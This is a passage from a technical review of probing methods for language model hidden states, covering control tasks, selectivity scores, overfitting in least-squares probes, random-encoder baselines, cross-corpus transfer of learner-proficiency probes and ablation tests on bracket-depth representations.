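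The control must also have the same label distribution as the real task. Integers drawn evenly from 0 to 8 have a variance of 6.67, probably far more than the syllable counts of common English words. If the real counts had a variance of 1, Liao and Shi's best R² of 0.713 would correspond to an MSE of 0.287, and the ratio formula would give a selectivity of at least 0.96. Liao and Shi avoid this problem by reporting R², which divides the error by the variance of each set of labels, but shuffling the real labels avoids it for every score.

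Rounded scores behave similarly. If a control probe predicts values close to the mean, rounding makes its predictions constant. Subtracting its score from every probe's score does not change their ranking, so this control cannot resolve a disagreement between MSE and F1.

### How least squares inflates the control error

Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty on large weights, can make k far larger than 1. Suppose the n training labels y have a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², and are unrelated to the hidden states, which have d entries each. Since there is nothing to learn, the ideal weights are all zero. If X is the matrix of training hidden states, the fitted weights are

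ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and their covariance is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For new hidden states with mean 0 and covariance Σ, the expected squared size of the prediction is therefore

σ² × trace(Σ × E[(XᵀX)⁻¹]).

If the hidden states are normally distributed, E[(XᵀX)⁻¹] equals Σ⁻¹ / (n − d − 1). The trace is then d / (n − d − 1). These predictions are pure noise, so their squared size adds to the label variance:

expected control MSE = σ² × (1 + d / (n − d − 1)).

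Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. They gave the model sequences of numbers in which the steps between neighbouring numbers eventually repeat, and probed for one of the steps and for the last number. With 4,500 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, k is 1 + 4,096 / 403, or about 11.2, so a control probe would have an R² of about −10.

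The real probe suffers from the same noise. Let ρ² be the R² that a linear probe could reach with unlimited training data. If the part it cannot explain is random noise, then the test MSE is k(1 − ρ²)σ², and the two formulas give

ratio = ρ²

difference = k × ρ².

The table shows the results for ρ² = 0.95 and 4,096 dimensions.

| Training examples | k | Control R² | Real R² | Ratio | Difference |
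|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 11.16 | −10.16 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 10.61 |
| 8,192 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 20,480 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 40,960 | 1.11 | −0.11 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

The difference is largest for the smallest training set, where it makes a mediocre probe look very good. The ratio cancels the noise and estimates what a linear probe could achieve with more data. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't describe the probe the researcher trained. With 4,500 examples, a probe that predicts new data no better than the mean would still have a ratio of 0.91.

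Chowdhury and colleagues plot the real and control scores side by side instead of computing selectivity. With real labels, R² for the step stabilises above 0.8 after layer 7, and they describe the control R² as negative. A negative value fits the formula but doesn't confirm the elevenfold inflation. The true factor may be different because real hidden states are not normally distributed.

They interpret the poor control scores as evidence that the information is stored at specific positions in the sequence. But with k = 11.2, R² is negative whenever ρ² is below 0.91, so a negative R² is weak evidence that the information is absent. A test R² of 0.8 corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.98, which suggests that they also underestimate their successful probes.

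It is also unclear which control they ran. The plot caption mentions shuffled labels, but the text describes hidden states taken from a different token. In the printed example, the number at that other token is 409 and the last number is 450, on a scale from 0 to 999. If the two are usually this close, hidden states from the other token should predict the last number fairly well. The control did poorly, which fits shuffled labels better.

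Overfitting affects rounded scores less, because accuracy cannot fall below 0. In the earlier calculation for tree depth, always predicting the mean gave an accuracy of 26%. A control probe with k = 11.2 would get about 8%. Overfitting therefore adds about 18 percentage points, or 0.18, to selectivity measured by accuracy, but about 10 to the difference in R², which normally has a maximum of 1.

The difference formula can also hide a fault that ruins the predictions. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a token's log-probability, which has a mean of −6.93, but training was too short for the probe's constant term to reach this value. For the smaller Pythia model, the typical R² was −2.99, although the predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values. Subtracting the mean from the labels before training raised R² to 0.83.

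Such an offset lowers the real and the control R² by about the same amount, so their difference, the selectivity, barely changes. A probe for sentence length could fail in the same way if the average sentence has 20 words. Almost all its rounded predictions would be wrong, but its selectivity would look normal.

### When tree depth has negative selectivity

Wang and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's control task to word depth in two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative in both models at all 19 training checkpoints they tested, meaning that probes predicted a word's randomly assigned label from the hidden state better than they predicted its true depth.

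Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily identify a word, whereas the word's depth depends on the rest of the sentence. On this account, selectivity is negative because this probe can memorize thousands of arbitrary labels more easily than it can predict depth, so the negative value doesn't mean that the models fail to encode depth. Selectivity rose steadily during pretraining but never became positive. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting their results for such tasks.

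A more direct check is to measure how well word identity predicts the real labels. For depth, a baseline would assign each word its most common depth in the training data. Wang and colleagues ran a similar baseline for a probe that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and a baseline that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%. The probe reached about 93%, so it used more than the identity of that word.

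The same study uses a different control for its regression tasks, which involve predicting how probable a token is on its own or after the preceding tokens. Wang and colleagues gave each token, pair or triple of tokens a random value, but the training and test sets shared none of these types, so a probe could not benefit from memorising the training values. The control R² was negative throughout, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real R², and above 1 for some tasks.

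The selectivities for depth and for token probability are therefore not comparable, even though the paper gives them the same name. One subtracts what a probe can achieve by memorising words, and the other adds a penalty for overfitting. This matters less for the paper's main purpose, finding when each property becomes readable during pretraining, because the control scores hardly changed over time and subtracting them barely affected the measured timing.

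### Objections to control tasks

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) objects that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results illustrate this. They trained the same linear probe on both layers of ELMo and on an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Hidden states | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
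|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Selectivity therefore depends on more than the probe's capacity, and Hewitt and Liang use this to compare layers. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, but word identity is also easier to read there, so a probe may rely on it more. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. This seems right, since high selectivity can result from good information about the property or from poor information about the word.

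Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a score that takes the effort of learning into account. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, using as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender divides the data into blocks. The n₁ labels in the first block cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train a probe on this block and use its probabilities to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks before encoding the third, and so on. The total length is

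L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state),

where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. A regular property soon becomes cheap to send. Random labels for word types remain expensive for longer, because the probe has to see each word before it can predict its label. Two tasks with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different lengths. Voita and Titov argue that accuracy barely separates pretrained from randomly initialised models, and they found description length more informative and more stable.

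For whole numbers, the usual classifier version has the same weakness as the cross-entropy loss: it ignores the order of the classes. A probe that outputs a normal distribution around its prediction would give credit for near misses. If its errors are normal and not much smaller than one unit, it saves about

½ log₂(Var(y) / MSE) = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits per label compared with a constant prediction. In the earlier calculation for tree structure, sentence length had an R² of 0.49 and the BERT probe 0.61. The savings would be 0.49 and 0.68 bits per sentence, before counting the cost of learning. Apart from that cost, this version ranks probes in the same order as MSE.

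*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) rejects the preference for weak probes. It treats probing as an estimate of how much information the hidden states contain about a property. A weak probe underestimates this amount, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. The paper also points out that hidden states cannot contain more information about a sentence's structure than the sentence itself.

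This is hard to dispute as a claim about information, but it implies that an untrained network that preserves the sentence contains as much information about tree depth as any language model. Researchers who want to know whether training made depth easier to read have to limit either the probe or its training data. Control tasks and description length are two ways to account for those limits.

### Untrained networks

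A random encoder is a network with untrained weights. Probing it shows how much a probe can recover from the input and the architecture alone. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech was 0.9 percentage points lower for the untrained network than for the better ELMo layer. In predicting each word's head in the syntax tree, the bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on the first layer of ELMo. Training therefore made a much larger difference on this second task, although the probe reached most of that accuracy on the untrained network.

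Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random encoders can do so well. They build on a theorem about kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. Suppose a random network has d output features, the inner product of two inputs' features approaches a kernel as d grows, and the property belongs to the class of functions that the kernel can express. Then for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, if d is large enough, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that some linear probe predicts the property with an MSE of at most ε.

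The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist in a wide enough network, but it doesn't give the width needed for a property such as tree depth. Nor does it guarantee that training a probe on a limited number of labelled sentences can find those weights. Extra dimensions also make fitting harder, as the least-squares calculation shows.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation that passed two underlying variables, each between −1 and 1, through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then a small network. Even when the network's weights were random, a linear probe on its output recovered both variables with an R² close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. From that width on, R² no longer distinguished the random network from one trained on the task.

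Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in the hidden states that a linear function of the property explains. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and only about 0.2 for the random network. The ordinary R², which measures how well the hidden states predict the property, was close to 1 for all three.

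Reverse predictivity for tree depth would be low even in a model that encodes depth perfectly. A single number can explain at most the share of variance along the hidden states' main direction of variation, and those states also represent much besides depth. A sensible comparison would be between trained and untrained versions of the same model.

The measure also misses curved encodings such as the digit circles. A researcher could account for them by calculating the mean hidden state for each depth and measuring how much variance these means explain.

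Outside the simulation, all the trained models that Kutluozen and colleagues studied are vision models, so the results are not direct evidence about language models. They found more structure in these models than a random network would produce, but much less than if the tested factors dominated the hidden states. The simulation's two smooth variables also differ greatly from tree depth, which can change when a single word moves.

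Liao and Shi's results on syllables show why an untrained language model is a stricter control than the random vectors they used. Those vectors carried no information about the word, so the probes were bound to fail. An untrained model still receives the word's tokens in order, and the number of tokens alone can be a strong clue to the number of syllables.

Liao and Shi compared two sets of 1,000 words for each model. In the aligned set, the tokenizer splits every word exactly at its syllable boundaries. In the misaligned set, token and syllable boundaries differ at more than a quarter of the possible positions. For example, Llama 3 splits "musical" into "mus" and "ical", but the syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal". The table gives the highest R² among the layers reported.

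| Model | Aligned words | Misaligned words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.626 |
| GPT-2 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 0.967 | 0.787 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.913 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.939 | 0.789 |

Liao and Shi conclude that models represent the sound structure of words better when tokens match syllables. But in the aligned set, the number of tokens always equals the number of syllables, so counting tokens would give an R² of exactly 1 without any knowledge of pronunciation.

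BERT's score of 0.999 comes from the input, before the first layer. The probe reads the last token, and BERT adds a position vector to each token, so the probe could probably get the count from the last token's position. An untrained BERT also adds position vectors and would probably score almost as well. The misaligned words are a better test, but their token counts may still correlate with their syllable counts. To separate the two, Liao and Shi would need to report the R² of token count alone, or of an untrained model with the same tokenizer.

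## Evidence from texts the probe was not trained on

Most of the studies so far drew their training and test texts from the same collection. A probe can then do well by learning something peculiar to that collection, such as the topics that advanced learners write about. Testing it on a different collection removes this advantage. The mix of labels usually differs too, which changes the scores even if the probe works as before.

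### Five probes for learners' essays

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan asked whether embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, encode proficiency in a way that holds across languages. Their nine corpora contain essays in Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. They ran the essays through seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on every fifth layer. The probes predicted one of five proficiency levels, A1, A2, B1, B2 or C+, where C+ merges the levels above B2.

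In one test, they held out 20% of the essays from all the corpora together. In the other, they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each corpus. They compared five kinds of probe:

- **Linear regression** predicts a number and assumes equal steps along one direction.
- **Ordinal regression** allows uneven steps along one direction.
- **Logistic regression** ignores the order of the levels.
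- **The MLP regressor**, a neural network with one hidden layer, also predicts a number on an evenly spaced scale, but it can follow a curved path through the hidden states.
- **The MLP classifier** is a similar network with one output per level, and assumes neither order nor spacing.

The ordinal probe computes a score s = w·h and four thresholds θ₁ to θ₄. It models the probability that an essay is at level k or below as

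P(level ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − θₖ)).

Suppose typical essays at the five levels get the scores below, and the probe has learned thresholds of 2.1, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.0.

| True level | Code | Typical score | Rounded at .5 | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1.9 | A2 | A1 |
| A2 | 2 | 2.3 | A2 | A2 |
| B1 | 3 | 3.0 | B1 | B1 |
| B2 | 4 | 3.8 | B2 | B2 |
| C+ | 5 | 4.2 | B2 | C+ |

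Rounding gets both extremes wrong because the scores are compressed. The thresholds correct this, though they cannot separate levels whose scores overlap.

The ordinal probe also differs from the others in that it predicts the median level rather than the mean or the most likely one, because its prediction changes where P(level ≤ k) passes one half. For an essay with a 45% chance of being A1, 40% of being A2 and 15% of being B1, a classifier predicts A1 and the ordinal probe predicts A2.

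### Results on familiar and unseen corpora

The probes' average quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large misses most, was 0.587 on familiar corpora and 0.379 on unseen ones. A surface baseline using only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 and 0.336. The probes' lead over the baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

The lead on unseen corpora may be even smaller, at about 0.02. Averaging the results in the paper's table reproduces the 0.587 but gives only 0.36 for unseen corpora.

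The next table averages the results over all layers of five models. It omits Google's Gemma and the Llama model because their rows for ordinal and logistic regression share many identical figures, which looks like a copying error.

| Probe | Kappa, familiar | Kappa, unseen | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
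| Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| MLP regressor | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| MLP classifier | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Surface baseline | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

On familiar corpora, ordinal and logistic regression have the same kappa, but logistic regression has a clearly higher macro F1. On Qwen3-4B, the MLP regressor has a higher kappa than logistic regression (0.675 to 0.659) but a lower macro F1 (0.481 to 0.524). This is likely because regressors compress their predictions towards the middle, so they find fewer of the essays at the rare extremes.

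On unseen corpora, every probe's macro F1 is within 0.02 of the baseline's. Some of the fall in macro F1 probably comes from missing levels. The Italian corpus, for example, has no C+ essays and only two at B2, so a single false prediction of C+ can add a class with an F1 of 0 to the average.

Overfitting seems to explain part of the poor transfer. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan fitted linear regression with a light ridge penalty, and it does worst on the models with the largest hidden states.

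| Size of hidden state | Model | Kappa, familiar | Kappa, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Gemma 0.3B | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1,024 | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | E5-Large 0.6B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | Qwen3 8B | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | Llama 8B | 0.49 | 0.28 |

With about 4,800 training essays and 4,096 weights, least squares without a penalty would fit a lot of noise. This problem is smaller for the two models with 1,024 dimensions, where linear and ordinal regression differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on both tests. Allowing uneven steps between levels therefore brought almost no gain for these models.

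The paper names the MLP regressor on Qwen3-8B as the best performer on unseen corpora, with a kappa of 0.512 at its best layer, but its table gives a higher kappa, 0.520, for plain linear regression on E5-Large. That score is well above the surface baseline, so transfer did not fail equally everywhere. However, picking the best layer after seeing the test results favours the probe.

Part of the drop in kappa comes from the design of the two tests. If A1 counts as 1 and C+ as 5, the average level ranges from 2.5 in the Italian corpus to 4.1 in one of the English ones. When all nine corpora are in the test set, a probe can raise its kappa by recognising which corpus an essay belongs to. A probe that assigned B2 to every essay in the three corpora with the highest averages, A2 to those in the two with the lowest, and B1 to the rest would get a kappa of 0.34 without assessing any individual essay.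 Within one corpus, it would assign every essay the same level and get a kappa of 0. A fairer comparison would also score the essays in the nine-corpus test separately for each corpus.

### Predictions that leave the scale

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan examined the residuals, the differences between predicted and true levels, for both regression probes on Qwen3-4B. Linear regression occasionally predicted values below A1 or above C+ on familiar corpora, and did so far more often on unseen corpora. After layer 25, they found no linear representation that generalised.

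They also fitted linear regressions to all the layers and rescaled each layer's predictions so that the lowest became A1 and the highest C+. On unseen corpora, the residuals became very large around layer 27 and the predictions approached a uniform distribution over the levels. They concluded that the probes learned properties of the corpora, such as topic, language and rating method.

The paper suggests that the model's representation of proficiency changes from linear to non-linear around layer 25. This is plausible, but ordinal regression, which also uses a single direction, averaged a kappa of 0.665 over this model's layers on familiar corpora, almost the same as the MLP regressor's 0.675. Overfitting could also explain predictions this scattered. Values far outside the scale suggest that the probe puts large weights on directions that vary in the new corpus for reasons unrelated to proficiency.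 A stronger ridge penalty would be an easy way to test this explanation.

If every prediction for a new corpus is three levels too high, clipping turns most of them into C+, the highest level, and kappa falls to nearly 0 even if the probe ranks the essays perfectly. A rank correlation within each corpus, computed before clipping, would measure the ranking separately from this offset.

### The same errors with a different mix of levels

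Suppose a probe makes the following errors in every corpus.

| True level | Predicted A2 | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B1 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

A broad corpus has 40 essays at A2, 20 at B1 and 40 at B2. A narrow one has 10, 80 and 10.

| Score | Broad corpus | Narrow corpus |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.76 |
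| Weighted F1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Macro F1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| R² | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Macro recall | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The probe looks better on the narrow corpus than on the broad one by MSE and weighted F1, but much worse by R² and kappa. MSE falls because B1, the level with the smallest errors, is more common in the narrow corpus. R² falls because the variance of the labels shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, proportionally more than the MSE does. The rise in weighted F1 is misleading because always answering B1 would score 0.71 on the narrow corpus, while no constant answer would exceed 0.23 on the broad one.

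Only macro recall, the unweighted average of the recall at each level, stays the same. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls this property prevalence invariance and shows that weighted and macro F1 both lack it. Both F1 scores use precision, which depends on how many essays from other levels there are to mislabel. In an extreme two-class example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 0.1%, although the error rate within each class stayed fixed.

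Weighted F1 can fall when a researcher adds a correctly classified example. Suppose 99 of 100 texts have depth 3, and the probe labels 50 of them correctly and the other 49 as depth 9. The remaining text has depth 9, and the probe labels it correctly. Weighted F1 is 0.665. Adding another correctly classified text of depth 9 lowers the score to 0.659, because the extra text increases the weight of a class with a very low F1.

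Opitz proposes reweighting the examples so that every class counts equally before computing the score. In the two-corpus example, this gives both corpora a weighted F1 of 0.68 and an R² of 0.50. Reweighting cannot help with levels that are missing from a corpus, and if a level has only one essay, that essay counts as much as all the essays at another level combined.

The variance of the levels differs between the learner corpora, so the same MSE can correspond to very different values of R². An MSE of 0.5 would give an R² of −0.54 in the Italian corpus, where the variance is 0.33, and 0.75 in COPLE2, one of the Portuguese corpora, where it is 1.96.

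R² also depends on the choice of baseline. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) defines R² on new data as a comparison with a baseline prediction. The usual formula uses the mean of the test corpus as the baseline, but that mean can't be computed from the training data. With the mean of the other eight corpora as the baseline, the same MSE of 0.5 on the Italian essays would give an R² of 0.38.

A change in how common each label is can also make two models falsely appear to differ in performance. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a study of medical prediction from patient data tables, reports an apparent F1 gain of 0.089 on a diabetes dataset where positive cases were more common in the new population. The gain disappeared when the baseline's decision threshold was also chosen on the original data. Ordinal probes are vulnerable to the same problem because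 their learned thresholds partly reflect how common each level was in training.

### Good ranking on the wrong scale

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of ordinal probe to predict expert ratings of news summaries. They asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 to rate 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A model's reported score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gave each one, then rounded. The probes read the hidden state just before the model produced its rating. The researchers trained the probes on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320.

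In seven of eight comparisons, probes on the full hidden state agreed with the experts better than the reported scores did. The gap was largest for fluency. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Prediction of expert fluency rating | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own score, rounded | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Ordinal regression on its five rating probabilities | 0.38 | 0.39 |
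| Ordinal regression on the hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Ordinal regression on 13 surface features | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The models' unrounded scores had rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with the expert ratings, so the negative values don't mean that the models ranked the summaries backwards. But the median expert rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and the models usually scored them lower. Gemma's rounded score matched the experts on only 13%.

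Refitting the models' own rating probabilities to the experts' scale closed about 80% of the gap between the reported score and the hidden-state probe for Gemma, and 72% for Qwen. Most of the hidden states' apparent advantage on fluency therefore came from learning the experts' scale. Any comparison between a trained probe and a model's untrained answers should include this control.

The train-test split is a weakness because Haldar and colleagues did not hold out whole systems or articles for testing. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles, and the identity of the system explains up to 31% of the variance in the ratings, so a probe could score better by recognising which system wrote a summary. The poor results of the 13 surface features are some evidence against this, but hidden states may identify a system in ways that those features do not. Holding out whole systems would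 be a stronger test.

### Words shared by training and test texts

A random split of sentences leaves many of the same words in both the training and test sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, counted the test items that also occurred in training, always with the same label. In part-of-speech tagging, memorising those labels would be enough to correctly label 90% of the test items on the English Web Treebank and 97% on the Penn Treebank.

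They then removed these items and scored probes on BERT and on an untrained copy of it. The paper reports the accuracy after removal and the relative drop, which together give the original accuracy.

| Task and probe | BERT, all items | BERT, after removal | Untrained, all items | Untrained, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Web Treebank, linear | 94% | 80% | 63% | 26% |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank, neural network | 97% | 84% | 83% | 49% |
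| Type of syntactic relation, Penn Treebank, linear | 87% | 79% | 53% | 34% |
| Whether two words are linked, Web Treebank, linear | 70% | 67% | 66% | 63% |

In the first three rows, the untrained network loses far more accuracy than BERT, probably because much of its original score came from memorised words. The last row shows no such effect. The remaining items are also harder in general because they include words with several possible labels, so memorisation does not account for the whole drop.

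Changing the topic lowers a probe's score less than changing the words does, at least for syntax. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, trained linear probes on arguments about some topics, such as gun control, and tested them on others. Compared with a split that mixed the topics, average macro F1 over eight models fell by 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for syntactic relations, and 11 for whether an argument was for or against its topic.

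For parts of speech, macro F1 on words absent from the probe's training data was about 16 points below the score for the full test set, even with mixed topics. If the score were accuracy, and these words made up 14% of the test items as they did here, the other 86% would have to score about 2.6 points above the full set. Their macro F1 was only 0.2 points higher, so part of the gap may come from the mix of labels. Unseen words are probably mostly nouns and names, which would leave very few examples of the other classes.

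In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on BERT to name the syntactic relation between two linked words. The training pairs were all adjacent words, and the test pairs were at least five words apart. Accuracy never exceeded 46%. Adding pairs two words apart to the training data raised the maximum to 62%. A control probe trained on pairs at all distances reached 85% on the same test items, so most of the failure came from the restricted training data.

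The same design would suit tree depth, but it requires a regression probe. If a researcher trains on depths up to 5 and tests on depths of 6 to 8, a classifier or an ordinal probe will get every answer wrong, because neither can predict a value it has not seen in training.

### Reasons a probe fails to transfer

When a probe fails on new texts, the rule it learned doesn't work on them, but the model may still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives an example from another task, predicting whether a model's answers are correct. Probes trained on one kind of question did poorly on another. Probes trained and tested on each kind separately still performed well, so the information was present but its relation to the hidden states had changed.

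The probe may also have used the wrong directions when better ones were available. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception in the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Restricting the probes to a few of the main directions of variation in the training data let them transfer almost as well as probes trained on the test data. Picking those directions without labelled test data was harder. Using a language model to choose them based on example texts closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25% on another.

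For proficiency, the labels are another possible cause. One of the English corpora has levels derived from pairwise comparisons by 37 judges, while one of the Portuguese corpora uses the level of the course that the learner attended. Essays showing the same proficiency may therefore be labeled B1 in one corpus and B2 in the other, in which case even a model that encoded proficiency perfectly would appear to fail. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's results are good evidence that their probes don't measure proficiency reliably in new corpora, but weaker evidence that the models have no general representation of it.

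Training a new probe within the held-out corpus would help distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds, the model's representations of those texts contain the information. If the old probe also succeeds after refitting only its thresholds on a few labelled essays, the direction carried over and only the scale changed. If the new probe fails, the corpus may be too small, since the Arabic corpus has only 209 essays.

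Even when a probe transfers to new texts, its score should be compared with a surface baseline, because simple cues can transfer too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests probes across 40 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and reports higher accuracy between sets with more similar vocabulary and sentence lengths.

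## Evidence from interventions and from what models do

A probe can beat every baseline and work on new texts even if the language model does not use the property. To test whether the model uses it, researchers either change the hidden states and check whether the model's output changes as expected, or compare probe scores with the model's performance on a task that requires the property. Both tests are easiest to interpret for artificial bracket languages, where the rules determine when a model needs the bracket count.

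### Counting open brackets

Tiwari and colleagues trained small single-layer transformers on four such languages. Dyck-1 consists of balanced strings of round brackets. Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6 interleave two, four or six balanced strings, each with its own kind of bracket, so ([)] is valid in Shuffle-2. A program that checks these strings needs one counter per kind of bracket. The models learned to predict the set of symbols that could come next.

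The probes used the final hidden states for strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with 8,000 strings for training and 2,000 for validation. They ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks, and each predicted the depth of one counter, treating each depth value as a class.

Tiwari and colleagues fitted both regression probes and classifiers to only one model, a transformer they built with Tracr, which converts a program into network weights. The Tracr model implements a known program for Dyck-1, so sound probes should find the depth there, and they report that theirs did. This check could only reveal a failure to find depth that is present. A second compiled program that never counts brackets would have shown whether the probes also find depth where the model has no use for it.

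In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Nishit Singh lists some of the selectivities that the earlier team found for linear probes.

| Language | Counter | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that depth is easier to decode in the larger languages because each counter changes less often. The control may also contribute to this pattern. A selectivity of 85.8% means that the control probe was right at most 14.2% of the time. In Shuffle-6, 50 symbols give each counter about eight on average, so its depth should rarely exceed 4. The most common depth must then cover at least a fifth of the positions, and a probe trained on shuffled labels could reach that accuracy by always predicting that depth. The control labels therefore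 probably did not keep the real frequencies of the depths. If so, these selectivities include the accuracy a probe could get by always predicting the most common depth, which is likely to be higher in the larger languages.

Singh then tested whether the models use the depth. The linear probe has one row of weights for each depth, and a singular value decomposition of these rows gives the direction w to which the probe's class scores respond most strongly. Singh removed a share α of each final hidden state's component along w,

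h′ = h − α(w·h)w,

and passed the result to the output layer. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly 0%. Accuracy at individual positions fell less. Removing random directions had no effect.

The collapse looks larger than it is, because one mistake makes the whole string count as wrong. If a model is right at 90% of positions and its errors are independent, it gets only 7% of 25-symbol strings entirely right. The random control is also weak, because a random direction in 64 dimensions accounts for less than 2% of a hidden state's squared length on average, and w may account for far more. Removing an unrelated direction with the same variance as w would have been a fairer comparison.

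The task does not require the exact depth at the output. An opening bracket is always valid, and a closing bracket is valid whenever its counter is above 0. The model has only one layer, so only the output layer reads the final hidden states, and a correct prediction does not depend on whether those states distinguish depth 3 from depth 4. The ablation is good evidence that the output depends on a direction related to depth, but not that the model uses the full count, which the probe's accuracy measures. Moving a hidden state from depth 1 to depth 0 should make the model predict that the closing bracket is invalid, while moving it from 4 to 3 should not change the prediction.

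The same reasoning may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that removing depth did little harm. Their two-layer models learned a language with 20 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The models got 98.2% to 100% of closing brackets right when scored on those at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to identify the kind of the most recent bracket that is still open, which depth does not determine.

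### Ordered values in Gemma and Qwen

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied ordered values in three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B). They fitted logistic regressions for bracket depth, the indentation level of Python code, and row and column positions in tables. They used ridge regression for a number's order of magnitude, from 0 to 8.

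For each property, the experiment averaged the hidden states of all tokens with the same value and found the three directions in which these averages varied most. It then replaced a token's components in those directions with those of a token that had a different value, and applied the probe to the result. The table shows the scores for the smaller Gemma model, which are accuracies except in the last row.

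| Property | Before | After replacing the three directions | After replacing three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Indentation | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Table row | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Table column | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Order of magnitude (R²) | 0.51 | −7.73 | 0.51 |

Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that these drops show where the information is but not whether the model uses it, because they measured the probe's output and not the model's. A successful probe has to rely on directions in which the values differ, so swapping in another token's components in those directions should mislead it.

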